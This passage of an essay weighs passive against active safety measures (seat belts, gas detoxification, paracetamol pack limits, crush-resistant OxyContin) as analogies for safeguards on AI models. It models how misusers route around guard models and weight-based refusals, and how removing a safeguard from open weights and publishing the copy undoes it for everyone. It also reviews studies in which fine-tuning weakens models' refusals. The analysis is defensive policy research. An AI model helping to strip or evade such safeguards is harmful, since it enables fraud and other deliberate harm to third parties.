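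Other seat belt campaigns did little better. *Review of Programs Designed to Encourage Use of Safety Belts* (Bigelow, 1979) describes a nine-week campaign in Michigan that cost about $900,000. Two independent surveys afterward found no significant change. An intensive campaign in Ontario raised belt use from 15.5% to about 17.5%. Few experts at the time thought publicity alone could get more than 20–30% of people to wear seat belts.

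Persuasion can work better when it is personal. Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use*, ran a randomised trial with 218 young adults who did not always wear a seat belt. After six weeks of automated text messages, 41% said they always wore one, compared with 20% of the control group. Self-reports over such a short period are weaker evidence than roadside counts, but they suggest that the television result does not hold for every kind of message.

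From January 1972, the federal road safety agency required new cars to have either passive protection or a warning light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Nearly all manufacturers chose the buzzer. Drivers silenced it by leaving the belt permanently fastened behind them or by tying a knot in it. In counts at 138 sites in and around six cities, 25% of drivers of 1972 cars with the buzzer wore a belt, compared with 23% in 1972 cars without the buzzer.

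The agency required a much more forceful device, the starter interlock, on 1974 models without passive protection. The engine would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts in the right order. Baker and Haddon's early results showed belt use of about half in cars with the interlock and a quarter in cars without it. In larger counts at 138 sites, belt use was 59% in 1974 models and 28% in 1973 models with buzzers. No earlier device had come close to that rate, although four in ten drivers had still found a way around the interlock within the first year or so.

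Many owners disconnected the interlock, and many others complained to Congress. In 1974, Congress banned the agency from requiring an interlock or a buzzer lasting more than eight seconds. The agency replaced the interlock with a light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. Observers at Phoenix airport found that 13.1% of people driving rental cars with the new chime wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those whose cars had no reminder.

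Automotive Fleet's *Seat Belt Usage Down* (1977) reports that belt use in 1974 models had fallen to 29.2%, still higher than the 19.8% in brand-new cars. The interlock may therefore have left some people in the habit of wearing a belt. In *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock*, Robertson found that about two-thirds of drivers in 1974–76 models wore no belt, and argued that automatic protection combined with belt laws would achieve far more than better belts had.

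Automatic belts were a compromise between the two. In a 1977–78 roadside survey, about 78% of people in Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts wore them, compared with 33% in Rabbits with ordinary belts. Bigelow warns that the first figure is probably too high, because those cars also had an interlock and buyers who disliked the system could choose another car. Even so, about 20% of these owners got around a device they had chosen to buy.

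### Belt laws and medicine bottles

Belt laws got most people to wear seat belts, which the devices had not done. New York passed the first state law in 1984, and by 1992 the District of Columbia and 42 states had one. Observed belt use rose from 14% to 62% over those eight years. It reached 91.3% in 2025, according to *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), a survey by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, of 143,212 people in the front seats of cars, vans and pickup trucks.

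Seat belt laws still depend on people cooperating to avoid a fine, so they work only while someone enforces them, and only on people the police can see. Puerto Rico made belts compulsory early, and use was very high at first. When legislators replaced the fine for the first two offences with a warning, and police largely stopped enforcing the law, use fell to about 7%. It rose to a third when fines and enforcement returned, then fell to 7% again.

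Child-resistant packaging needs less policing because the manufacturer builds the protection into the container. The Institute of Medicine's *Reducing the Burden of Injury* (1999) calls the decline in childhood poisoning one of the most impressive achievements of injury prevention. In 1970, 226 American children under five died of poisoning. That year Congress passed a law requiring special containers and limiting a bottle of baby aspirin to 30 tablets, and by 1985 annual deaths had fallen to 55. Other changes, including the growth of poison control centres, may have contributed to the decline. A later study that allowed for long-term safety trends and changes in how many drugs people took still found a 45% lower death rate from prescription drugs, or about 460 fewer deaths between 1974 and 1992.

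The limit on tablets is the more passive half of this law because it works even if a parent leaves the cap off. A child who empties the bottle still gets no more than 30 tablets.

### Coverage multiplied by effect

Kelley (1975), in *Passive vs. Active = Life vs. Death*, held that passive measures bring great and lasting reductions in deaths, and that active ones bring far lower returns. That was a fair summary of the evidence in 1975, but it does not hold as a general rule. The total benefit of a measure is

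*B* = *c* × *e*,

where *c* is the share of people it covers and *e* is the reduction in risk for someone it covers. Passive measures usually have a high *c*, but that tells us nothing about *e*. A lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of death for someone in the front seat of a car by 45%. Federal estimates for a frontal air bag without a belt have been around 14%. The table applies these figures to every front-seat occupant, as if all of them were in cars and all faced the same risk.

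| Measure | Coverage (*c*) | Effect when it works (*e*) | Total reduction in deaths (*B*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belts at 1984 use | 14% | 45% | 6% |
| Belts at 1992 use | 62% | 45% | 28% |
| Belts at 2025 use | 91.3% | 45% | 41% |
| Air bags in every car, nobody belted | 100% | about 14% | about 14% |

At 1984 levels of belt use, an air bag in every car would have saved more than twice as many lives as belts did. The two would save the same number of lives at about 31% belt use, and above that belts, the active measure, save more. At current use, air bags would have to be three times as effective to match belts, so the exact estimate of their effectiveness hardly affects the comparison.

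Estimates of lives saved show the same pattern. NHTSA estimates that frontal air bags have saved more than 50,000 lives since carmakers widely adopted them in 1987, and that seat belts saved 14,955 in 2017 alone. At that rate, belts save 50,000 people in less than three and a half years. Timing explains part of the difference, because a new device reaches only people who buy new cars. Kahane notes that devices such as air bags have stayed about equally effective over the years, while the number of lives they save depends on how many vehicles have them.

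The rise in seat belt use would have been hard to predict in Haddon's time. In a survey from the late 1970s, 37% of Americans agreed that nothing anyone could do would make them use a belt most of the time. By 2025 fewer than 9% of people in front seats were unbelted, so most of those who said this either changed their behavior or were replaced by a generation that wore belts. It may be worth enforcing an active measure with low coverage before giving up on it.

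The simple formula overstates the benefit of active measures in one way, because people who decline protection tend to be in more danger. In 2024, only 8.8% of the front-seat occupants counted by observers were unbelted, but unbelted people made up 39.7% of daytime front-seat deaths. Of every 100 people who died, about 60 were wearing a belt. If belts cut the risk of death by 45%, about 110 belted people would have died without them. Belts therefore saved about 50 of the 150 people who would otherwise have died, a reduction of 33%, compared with 41% if everyone faced the same risk. By the same reasoning, the unbelted were nearly four times as likely as the belted to be in a crash that would kill an unprotected person.

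This is what one would expect from the Transportation Research Board's account of people who don't wear belts, many of whom also drink or speed. A more accurate formula adds up the groups separately:

*B* = Σ *h*ᵢ*c*ᵢ*e*ᵢ,

where *h*ᵢ is group *i*'s share of the harm that would occur without the measure. Coverage is worth most in the groups with a large *h*, and for active measures those are often the groups with a small *c*. With deliberate misuse this problem becomes extreme. A drunk driver may leave the belt off out of carelessness, but an attacker removes a safeguard because it works.

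### Risk compensation and the children killed by air bags

Some economists doubt that protection reduces harm as much as such sums imply. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who feel safer take more risks, so that they give back some of the benefit and pedestrians pay part of the cost. This is called risk compensation. Suppose that a measure makes dangerous crashes more frequent by a proportion *k*. It then saves no lives among vehicle occupants if

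(1 + *k*)(1 − *B*) = 1, or *k* = *B* / (1 − *B*).

If everyone wore a seat belt, crashes would have to become 82% more frequent to cancel the benefit. A 16% increase would cancel the benefit of an air bag with an effect of 14%.

The 45% figure for belts does not show whether drivers compensate by taking more risks, because it measures what happens once a crash has begun, and compensation would affect the number of crashes. Injury rates in the whole population are better evidence. A study of Texas found a significant drop in injuries involving drivers after the state introduced fines for not wearing a belt. The 45% fall in child deaths from prescription drugs is also a population figure, so it already includes any harm from parents who trusted the cap and left the bottle on a table. These results are evidence against full compensation but do not rule out a partial effect. Peltzman's point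 about pedestrians is harder to answer, since a belt does not protect the person a car hits.

People can become less careful in response to a protection only if they notice it. Few drivers think about their air bag on the way to work, but a buzzer is hard to ignore. If a clinic's staff know that a guard model checks every answer, they might stop reading the answers themselves, and the clinic would be worse off if the guard model missed many bad answers.

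The second objection is that a passive measure gives people no say. Early air bags killed front-seat passengers who had not agreed to the risk, and most of them could not have judged it. Automatic shoulder belts had a similar flaw. Many came with a lap belt that the occupant still had to fasten, and anyone who forgot could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash.

Engineers answered the objection to air bags by redesigning them. Passive measures have the advantage that one change at the factory protects everyone who buys the car afterwards, whereas fixing a flaw in an active measure may mean retraining millions of people. But the redesign did nothing for cars already on the road. Those cars eventually wear out and released weights do not, so a developer has more reason than a carmaker to test a passive safeguard before release on all the people it will affect.

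The interlock is an example of what can happen without such testing. The agency had funded only one study beforehand, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, 51% and 49% with two kinds of buzzer, and 56% with the interlock. The buzzer seemed to double belt use, yet it had almost no effect in cars that people owned. The Transportation Research Board attributes the contradiction partly to people being less likely to disable a device in a rented car than in their own. A third of the drivers in the study said they would disconnect the system if they had it at home.

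### Who can withdraw cooperation?

A hosted model is much like a rented car, and a downloaded model like an owned one, because a hosting company's customers have little opportunity to tamper with the safeguards. A safeguard that performs well in a test on a hosted service may therefore do nothing when the same model runs on a private machine.

Baker and Haddon's definition is not enough for misuse, because it concerns the cooperation of the person being protected. In most of their examples, that person is also the one who could interfere with the measure. A driver who disconnects an interlock, for instance, is the main person put at risk. In the fraud gang example, the victim and the operator are different people. A guard model on the gang's computer is passive protection for the bank customer, who doesn't have to do anything, but it can't help the customer if the gang has deleted it. Judging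 a safeguard against misuse therefore means asking whose cooperation it needs and whether that person can withdraw it.

| Safeguard | Who has to cooperate | Can that person withdraw? |
|---|---|---|
| Air bag | Car owner, by leaving it alone | Yes, but has little reason to |
| Starter interlock | Driver, on every trip | Yes, and many did |
| Child-resistant cap | Parent, after every dose | Yes, but the child cannot |
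| Guard model on the clinic's machine | Clinic, by leaving it on | Yes, but has good reason not to |
| Guard model on the gang's machine | Gang, by leaving it on | Yes, and will |
| Guard model at a hosting company | Hosting company | Yes, but its customers cannot |
| Refusals in the weights | Anyone who fine-tunes the model | Yes, on purpose or by accident |
| Knowledge the model never learned | Nobody after release | There is nothing to withdraw |

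The three rows for guard models describe the same software. If it is switched on by default, it protects the clinic's patients as passively as an air bag, and the clinic has to act only to remove it. On the gang's machine, it works only if the gang chooses to keep it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guard model blocks 80% of harmful answers, and that 90% of clinics but only 5% of gangs leave it on. It then prevents 72% of the harm from clinics and 4% of the harm from gangs. If each group caused half the harm, the overall figure would be 38%, which is far from the rate for either group.

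Developers could try to make the guard model harder to remove, as the agency did when it replaced the buzzer with the interlock. According to the Transportation Research Board, motorists can defeat a device that annoys them by disabling it, buying a different product, or taking political action. If enough of them do so, its real effect may fall to zero however well it works in principle. Someone who wants to get round a guard model can delete it or download another model in an afternoon. Ordinary users will do the same if the guard model blocks too many harmless requests, so making it stricter to stop gangs may lead some of the clinics to remove it or switch models.

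Refusals in the weights also depend on cooperation, though less obviously. They work slightly better than a guard model against the gang, which would need to do some fine-tuning to remove them. A guard model works better for the clinic, because staff would have to switch it off deliberately. They weakened the refusals without noticing, and nobody had told them that the refusals depended on their cooperation.

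If a developer filters material on dangerous pathogens out of the training data, the protection doesn't depend on users being careful or well-intentioned, because there is no safeguard to switch off and no refusal to train away. An attacker who wants the missing knowledge has to find it elsewhere and add it, by fine-tuning the model or including it in the request. Unlike removing a safeguard, this requires having the material and often understanding it. How much harder it is in practice varies by subject and has to be tested empirically.

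This protection resembles the 30-tablet limit on baby aspirin, which works even when the parent has left the cap off. Its drawback, as with other passive measures, is that nobody can opt out, even a vaccine researcher with a good reason to ask about pathogens. It also doesn't help the clinic's patient, because removing information about drug doses from the model would probably make its answer worse.

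## What happens to a safeguard when someone wants the harm

An attacker who finds that a model knows nothing about dangerous pathogens can look for the information elsewhere. Researchers call this substitution, which means switching to another way of causing harm when the first is blocked. If everyone switched, safeguards against deliberate harm would achieve very little, so it matters how many people do. The best evidence comes from crime and from suicide prevention, where researchers call measures that make a method harder to get or less deadly means restriction. Suicide is relevant because a suicidal person who meets a barrier may also look for a way round it.

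### The removal of toxic gas from British homes

In the 1950s British households cooked with coal gas, which contained carbon monoxide. From 1958 suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide or switched to natural gas. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviews 62 studies of this and similar changes in 26 countries. In England and Wales, gas suicides fell by 85% between 1962–63 and 1970–71, and suicides by all methods fell by 33%. Gas had accounted for about 43% of suicides at the start, so the fall in total suicides was more than nine-tenths as large as the fall in gas suicides.

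In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) found that gas suicides declined in every age and sex group while the carbon monoxide content of the gas was falling. He concluded that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary helplines could have caused the decline. He also found that suicides by other methods had generally risen, markedly in some groups, as one would expect if some people had switched methods.

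The result from England and Wales looks less secure when compared with Scotland and the Netherlands, as Clarke and Mayhew (1989) did in *Crime as Opportunity*. In Scotland, gas suicides fell by 95% but the overall suicide rate fell by only 10%. In the Netherlands, gas suicides almost disappeared while the overall rate rose by 31%. Clarke and Mayhew argued that a general rise in suicide had masked the benefit in both countries, but conceded that their evidence did not rule out the possibility that people had switched to other methods.

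The sizes of the changes help to distinguish substitution from a separate rise in suicides by other methods. In Belgium gas accounted for only about 4% of suicides, and the rise in other methods was nearly ten times as large as the fall in gas suicides, so hardly any of it can have been substitution. In the Netherlands the rise was two and a half times the fall. Something else was clearly increasing suicide in parts of Europe in those years. Unemployment is one possible cause. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, report that between 1955 and 1980 it rose and fell closely with British suicides by methods other than gas (a correlation of +0.88). Scotland is harder to interpret, because the rise in other methods there was about three-quarters of the fall in gas suicides, so all of it could have been substitution.

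Lim and colleagues tested whether other methods of suicide replaced the restricted one after 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides, car exhaust and medicines. They plotted the change in suicides by the restricted poison against the change in suicides by other methods. A slope of −1 would mean that suicides by other methods rose by as much as suicides by the restricted poison fell. The slope was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14, and they concluded that changes in other methods were coincidental.

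This test is weaker than it looks because Lim and colleagues fitted the line with other methods on the horizontal axis, and those rates varied much more from place to place, for reasons unrelated to the restriction. Such variation flattens a fitted line, so even complete substitution would have produced a slope well short of −1. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (2025), a later overview of 20 reviews, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues interpreted the same gas data as evidence of some substitution. That seems the safer reading, and it is compatible with a large net benefit in England and Wales.

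Gas suppliers could also change what reached every home, whereas catalytic converters, which remove most of the carbon monoxide from car exhaust, came only with new cars. Exhaust suicides fell by 58% in England and Wales within six years, but in Australia they rose by about a third over a decade. Japan only partly reduced the carbon monoxide in exhaust, leaving it deadly, and exhaust suicides there doubled as more people bought cars.

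### Smaller packs of paracetamol

In September 1998 the British government limited packs of paracetamol, a common painkiller, to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, compared deaths in England and Wales over the next 11 years with the number that earlier trends predicted. Suicides and deaths of undetermined intent involving paracetamol were 43% lower, or 765 fewer. Including accidental poisonings, there were 990 fewer deaths, so the limit seems to have also prevented a couple of hundred accidental deaths. A more cautious method, which assumed that deaths would not have kept rising, gave a reduction of 36%.

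Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, found the same drop in paracetamol deaths after 1998 but doubted that the law caused it, because deaths from aspirin and antidepressants fell similarly. Aspirin is a poor comparison because the law limited those packs too, but the fall in antidepressant deaths is harder to dismiss. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that average annual deaths had fallen from 212 to 154, and that readers might well be puzzled by the claim that there was little evidence of an effect.

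Gunnell's later study, with five more years of data, found that deaths from other drugs fell by 25%, but without the sudden drop seen in paracetamol deaths in late 1998. Adjusting for this decline barely changed the paracetamol result. But the sudden drop disappeared when the researchers moved the starting point back to January 1998, when manufacturers had begun to change the packs. Studies in Scotland found no effect on deaths. The limit probably saved lives, though perhaps fewer than 765.

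If the law did work, it did so without reducing the number of people who took overdoses. At the Oxford hospital that Gunnell and colleagues monitored, non-fatal paracetamol overdoses averaged 567 a year before the law and 602 after it. But less of the drug was within reach, and the same group had earlier found that people were taking fewer tablets each time.

Interviews with 60 patients who had taken larger overdoses suggest why that could matter. Half had acted within an hour of first thinking about it, and a quarter within 15 minutes. Just over half already had tablets at home. Others had planned more, including nine who knew about the sales limit and had got round it. Brand, Bale and colleagues (2024), in *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England*, found the same division among 127 patients, about three-quarters of whom had used only what was in the house. Those who had bought tablets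 for the purpose took twice as many and scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent. A limit on packs therefore gives the most protection to people whose intent is weakest.

Ireland set lower pack limits than Britain, at 24 and 12 tablets, but the typical overdose there was no smaller because patients used more packs, an average of 2.6 against 2.1 in England. Gunnell and colleagues could not tell whether shops were ignoring the rules or households were keeping more packs. Either way, the lower limit added too little effort to change how much people took.

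### Guns locked away from children

Gun storage laws allow a direct comparison of accidental and deliberate harm, because researchers can measure one law's effect on accidents, suicides and assaults. Some American child-access-prevention laws, called negligence laws, make adults liable for storing a gun carelessly. The stricter ones apply if a child could have reached the gun, and the weaker ones only if a child did. Others, called recklessness laws, cover only adults who hand a gun to a child.

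*Child Access Prevention Firearm Laws and Firearm Fatalities Among Children* (Azad, Monuteaux and colleagues, 2020) compared states with and without such laws between 1991 and 2016, when 13,967 children under 15 died from gunshots. According to Daily Nurse, negligence laws were associated with 13% fewer accidental deaths, 12% fewer suicides and 15% fewer homicides. These figures are so close that intent appears to make no difference.

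Boston Children's Hospital's *Child access prevention laws spare gun deaths in children* reports that the strictest laws, by contrast, were associated with a 59% reduction in accidental deaths but a 29% reduction in gun deaths of all kinds. The second figure includes accidents, so the reduction in suicides and homicides combined must have been below 29%. Stricter storage seems to add more protection against accidents than against deliberate shootings, presumably because a toddler gives up at a locked cabinet, whereas some teenagers will look for the key or another gun.

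Recklessness laws had no measurable effect on deaths. *Preventable tragedies*, a study of accidental shootings by children, also found lower rates under stricter laws. Compared with states that had no storage law, the rate of these shootings was 72% lower where owners had to lock up any gun they were not carrying, 41% lower where the law applied if a child was likely to get the gun, and 24% lower where it applied only if a child actually got it. The rate was no lower under recklessness laws.

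These comparisons are between states that differ in many other ways. Steeg and colleagues consider the evidence on gun restrictions and suicide weak and the effects small. In *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), the research organisation RAND gives child-access laws its highest evidence rating for reducing gun suicides, accidents and homicides among the young. The two verdicts don't really conflict, since Steeg and colleagues were judging gun restrictions of every sort and RAND only this one law. In *Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws* (2020), Schell, Cefalu and colleagues looked at gun deaths at all ages from 1970 to 2016 and put the probability that they had fallen six years after a child-access law at 97%.

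The evidence that storage laws prevent some deliberate deaths is therefore fairly good. The laws resemble a child-resistant cap in that the adult who has to cooperate doesn't want anyone shot, and the young person who might want to use the gun doesn't control the lock. RAND points out that these laws govern how legal owners keep their guns, while most of the other policies it reviewed govern who can buy one.

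### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller that releases its dose slowly. People who misused it could crush the original pill and snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced that pill in the United States with a version that is hard to crush, break or dissolve. Purdue built this safeguard into the product and aimed it at people who were tampering with the old pill.

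The pill worked against the misuse it was designed to prevent. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* lists studies in which injecting and snorting of the drug declined, along with overdose deaths and poison-centre calls involving it. But people could still misuse the pill by swallowing it. In Canada, where legislators debated making such pills compulsory, most opioid deaths had not involved snorting or injecting pills.

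Many of those who could no longer use OxyContin as they wanted turned to heroin. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* summarises a study by Theodore Cicero and colleagues of patients entering treatment for opioid dependence from July 2009 to March 2012, which found that the share using heroin rose after the new pill came out. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* cites a comparison of states, which found that heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. A nationwide fall in the price of heroin would not easily explain that pattern, because it would also have affected states with little OxyContin misuse.

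The reformulation of OxyContin probably sped up a shift to heroin that had other causes too, but how much it contributed is unclear. In the same years, the authorities were closing pill mills, clinics that handed out opioid prescriptions with little medical supervision, and this also left dependent people without a supply. States with a lot of OxyContin misuse may also have had a lot of pill mills, which would make the two effects hard to separate. There is also evidence that people were already moving between prescription opioids and heroin. When a hospital's prescription opioid overdoses rose, its heroin overdoses later rose too, and the reverse was also true.

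The outcome was still much worse than with British gas. A person dependent on opioids wants the drug every day, so a delay of a few hours changes nothing. Heroin was for sale in much of the country, and *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* notes that it was cheaper and more dangerous than the pills. Some people who would have survived on OxyContin may have died because the safeguard worked and they switched to heroin.

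### How often crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists call substitution displacement, as when a burglar who finds one door locked tries the next. Ronald Clarke, the British criminologist who wrote about gas suicides with Mayhew, disagreed with what most people had long assumed, that displacement was inevitable. His approach, situational crime prevention, changes the setting rather than the offender's character, so that a crime takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. He saw the gas suicides as evidence that even a very serious act can depend on opportunity.

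Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects, which contained 574 separate checks for displacement, for example to another place or another type of crime. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the checks. In 27%, they found that crime also fell in places without the measures, perhaps because offenders didn't know how far the measures extended. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefit. When displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the reduction the project had achieved. A separate review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, reached much the same conclusion about projects covering larger areas.

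Guerette and Bowers counted checks, averaging five or six per project, so 26% is not the share of crimes that moved or of projects that failed. The coders recorded only whether the evidence was consistent with displacement, so the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a resource for police, advises treating the numbers as a general guide. Evaluators also find displacement only where they look for it, so their data will show a burglar who moves to the next street but probably not one who takes up internet fraud.

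Barriers on bridges can prevent some suicides and displace others. Lim and colleagues cite an analysis in which barriers cut suicides by 86% at the sites that had them, while suicides at nearby sites without barriers rose by 44%, for a net fall of 28%.

### What decides whether a barrier works

According to *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, the effect of blocking a suicide method depends on how lethal the method is, how lethal the alternative is and how strong the person's intent is. These three factors, together with the effort involved and who controls the barrier, account for most of the differences between the cases.

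| Measure | How long the intent usually lasts | Can the person undo the measure? | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas without carbon monoxide | Often briefly | No | Available, some less deadly | Large fall in England and Wales, disputed elsewhere |
| Smaller paracetamol packs | Often under an hour | Yes, with a little effort | More packs, other drugs | Probably fewer deaths, about as many overdoses |
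| Gun storage laws | Varies | Not easily, since an adult controls the lock | Other guns, other methods | Fewer deaths of each kind, most clearly accidents |
| Crush-resistant OxyContin | For years, in people who are dependent | Partly | Heroin, cheaper and deadlier | Less misuse of the pill, more heroin use |

How long someone wants the harm seems to matter most. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that suicidal crises are usually short and that people tend to have one method in mind, so a delay can outlast the danger. Delay does little to stop someone who will still want the same thing next month. In this respect, a fraud gang or anyone who plans an attack over weeks is much more like a dependent opioid user than a person in a suicidal crisis.

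The effort needed to get around a safeguard has to be large relative to what the person is prepared to do. Britain and Ireland began requiring an occupational licence to buy paraquat, a very poisonous weedkiller, and recorded suicides with it rose in both countries, though the numbers were small. Bans on pesticides did better. Sri Lanka had 19,800 fewer suicides in 1996–2005, after its bans, than in the ten years before. A ban eventually removes the poison for everyone, including people who could still reach it on a licence holder's farm.

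In all these cases, each person has to defeat the barrier themselves. When one Oxford patient got round the limit on paracetamol sales, nobody else got more tablets. If someone works out how to crush the new OxyContin and tells others, they still have to crush every pill themselves. None of the evidence on means restriction or displacement comes from a setting where one person can undo a safeguard for everyone. Open-weight models are such a setting, because anyone can publish a copy without safeguards.

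### A model of accidents and deliberate harm

The difference between the two kinds of harm becomes clearer in a simple model. All the numbers in it are invented. For accidents, the expected number is

*A* = *N* × *p* × (1 − *c* × *e*),

where *N* is the number of exposures, *p* is the risk of harm in each one without the safeguard, and *c* and *e* are the safeguard's coverage and effect, as in the seat belt calculation. Suppose patients put 100,000 questions about doses to clinics' chat windows in a year, and one in 1,000 would lead to harm. Without a safeguard there are 100 accidents. With the clinics' guard model from the earlier example (*c* = 0.9, *e* = 0.8), there are 28. A guard model half as good would leave 64. Any improvement in coverage or effect prevents some accidents, and a mediocre safeguard is worth having.

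Deliberate harm works differently because people choose how to cause it. A would-be misuser acts if

*V* > min(*k*₁, *k*₂, … , *k*ₘ),

where *V* is what the harm is worth to him and each *k* is the cost of one available route. Only the cheapest route counts. Blocking a route therefore helps only if it raises that minimum.

In a hypothetical group of 100 would-be fraudsters, the first is willing to work one hour to run the fraud, the second two hours, and so on up to 100. They can use one open model, which takes 10 hours, use a rival open model, which takes 12, or hire people to write the messages, which takes 30. With no safeguards, the 90 people willing to work more than 10 hours go ahead.

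The first developer now adds a safeguard that takes 50 hours to remove, so that route takes 60 hours. The fraudsters switch to the rival model, which takes 12 hours, and 88 of them still go ahead, so the very strong safeguard has stopped only two people. If the rival developer adds the same safeguard, the easiest route is hiring writers, and 70 go ahead. If there were also no writers to hire, only 40 would go ahead. How much the first developer's safeguard achieves depends almost entirely on things the developer doesn't control.

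| Situation | Cheapest route | People who act |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 10 hours | 90 |
| Safeguard on one model | 12 hours | 88 |
| Safeguards on both models | 30 hours | 70 |
| Safeguards on both models, no writers for hire | 60 hours | 40 |
| Safeguards on both models, one removed and the copy published | 11 hours | 89 |

The last row shows what happens when people copy each other. One person spends 50 hours removing the safeguard from the first model and publishes the result. Everyone else needs one extra hour to find and download it, so the route takes 11 hours instead of 60, and 89 people go ahead. Together, the two safeguards had stopped 20 fraudsters. They now stop one, whether or not writers are for hire. The person who removes the safeguard need not be a fraudster, as the case of the hobbyist with fiction writers in mind showed.

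What matters in this case is the chance that anybody at all removes the safeguard and publishes the copy. If each of *n* people with the weights does so with probability *q*, independently of the others, that chance is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each person who wants the harm independently has a one in 1,000 chance of defeating the safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for 100 people and above 99.99% for 10,000. To keep it at 10% with 10,000 people, each person's chance would have to be about one in 95,000. A safeguard that is merely tedious to remove will not keep the risk that low for a popular model, although it might for weights that only a few vetted organisations hold.

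Copying hardly changes the number of accidents, because the clinics have no reason to look for a copy without safeguards. The value of *c* stays roughly the same unless some of them download such a copy without realising that it lacks safeguards. A safeguard that stops one fraudster in 90 can therefore still prevent 72 accidents in 100.

The model so far counts only the people who act. A fuller version would multiply that number by the damage each one does, which can reverse a conclusion. If 90 people each cause one unit of damage, and a barrier stops 20 of them but drives the other 70 to a route twice as harmful, the total rises from 90 to 140. This is the fear about OxyContin. With paracetamol, by contrast, about as many people acted but each did less damage.

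### Skill, fear and ignorance

Would-be misusers differ in skill, which the model does not account for. Removing a safeguard might take a specialist 50 hours and be impossible for most fraudsters. If nobody can copy the specialist's work, a safeguard that looks weak to an expert could still stop most people. Once a copy without the safeguard is public, misusers only need to be able to download a file.

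It also leaves out the fear of being caught, which is half of what situational crime prevention relies on. One could add this to each route as the chance of being caught multiplied by the severity of the punishment. The addition might be large for a hosted model, since the company keeps logs. It is close to zero for a model on a private machine until the offender contacts a victim, and after that it depends little on which model he used.

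The formula's biggest omission is probably that people don't know all their alternatives. If they knew and compared every route, displacement would be nearly universal wherever alternatives were easy to use, but Guerette and Bowers found signs of it in only about a quarter of their checks. Many of the Oxford patients took paracetamol because it was in the cupboard, and burglars often keep to streets they know. People who meet a refusal from an open model may likewise give up because they have never heard that other versions exist. This protection is real, but it weakens whenever a news story or forum post mentions those versions.

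## Safeguards against accidental harm from open models

A clinic that fine-tunes a model on several thousand of its own letters can remove the model's refusals without meaning to, whereas a fraudster would seek out a model without them. Because the clinic's staff would welcome a safeguard, it doesn't have to withstand an attack, but it does have to work for people who may not know that anything has gone wrong.

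### Harmless fine-tuning and lost refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first demonstrated that fine-tuning a model on ordinary data can weaken its safeguards. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the models' answers from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5. They fine-tuned the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular datasets of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, making one pass through each.

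| Training data | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% | – | – |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers to 80%, about five times the effect of the accidental case. Refusals weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other subjects. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further, so a careless choice of settings can make a small loss of safety much larger.

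By 2026 researchers were testing already published medical models. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) posed 1,100 dangerous medical queries to 15 models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. One medical derivative, UltraMedical, did so for 61.2%, and another for only 4.8%. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test that uses Japanese conversations, compares two sizes of Qwen3 with their medical derivatives. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger, so the larger size did not prevent the decline. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that a medically fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure and showed more demographic bias.

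The results for individual models are less consistent. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), three families of medical models became less safe, but UltraMedical, which performed badly in Li and colleagues' tests, became safer. Medical fine-tuning evidently has no fixed effect on safety, and a good result on one test does not reliably predict a good result on another.

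The queries that Li and colleagues used also concern covert poisoning, date-rape drugs and lethal doses. They test how readily a medical model helps someone who intends harm, which is only indirect evidence of how it would answer a worried patient's question about blood thinners. All these studies count bad answers rather than injuries. Real accidents of this kind would be hard to trace, because the developer has no logs and the patient may never learn which model gave the advice.

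### Which examples do the damage

One explanation is that a few examples in the harmless data happen to change the weights in ways that weaken the refusal training. Researchers can look for such examples by computing the direction in which each would change the weights and comparing it with the direction for openly harmful examples. If this explanation were complete, a clinic could remove the letters that most weaken refusal and fine-tune safely on the rest.

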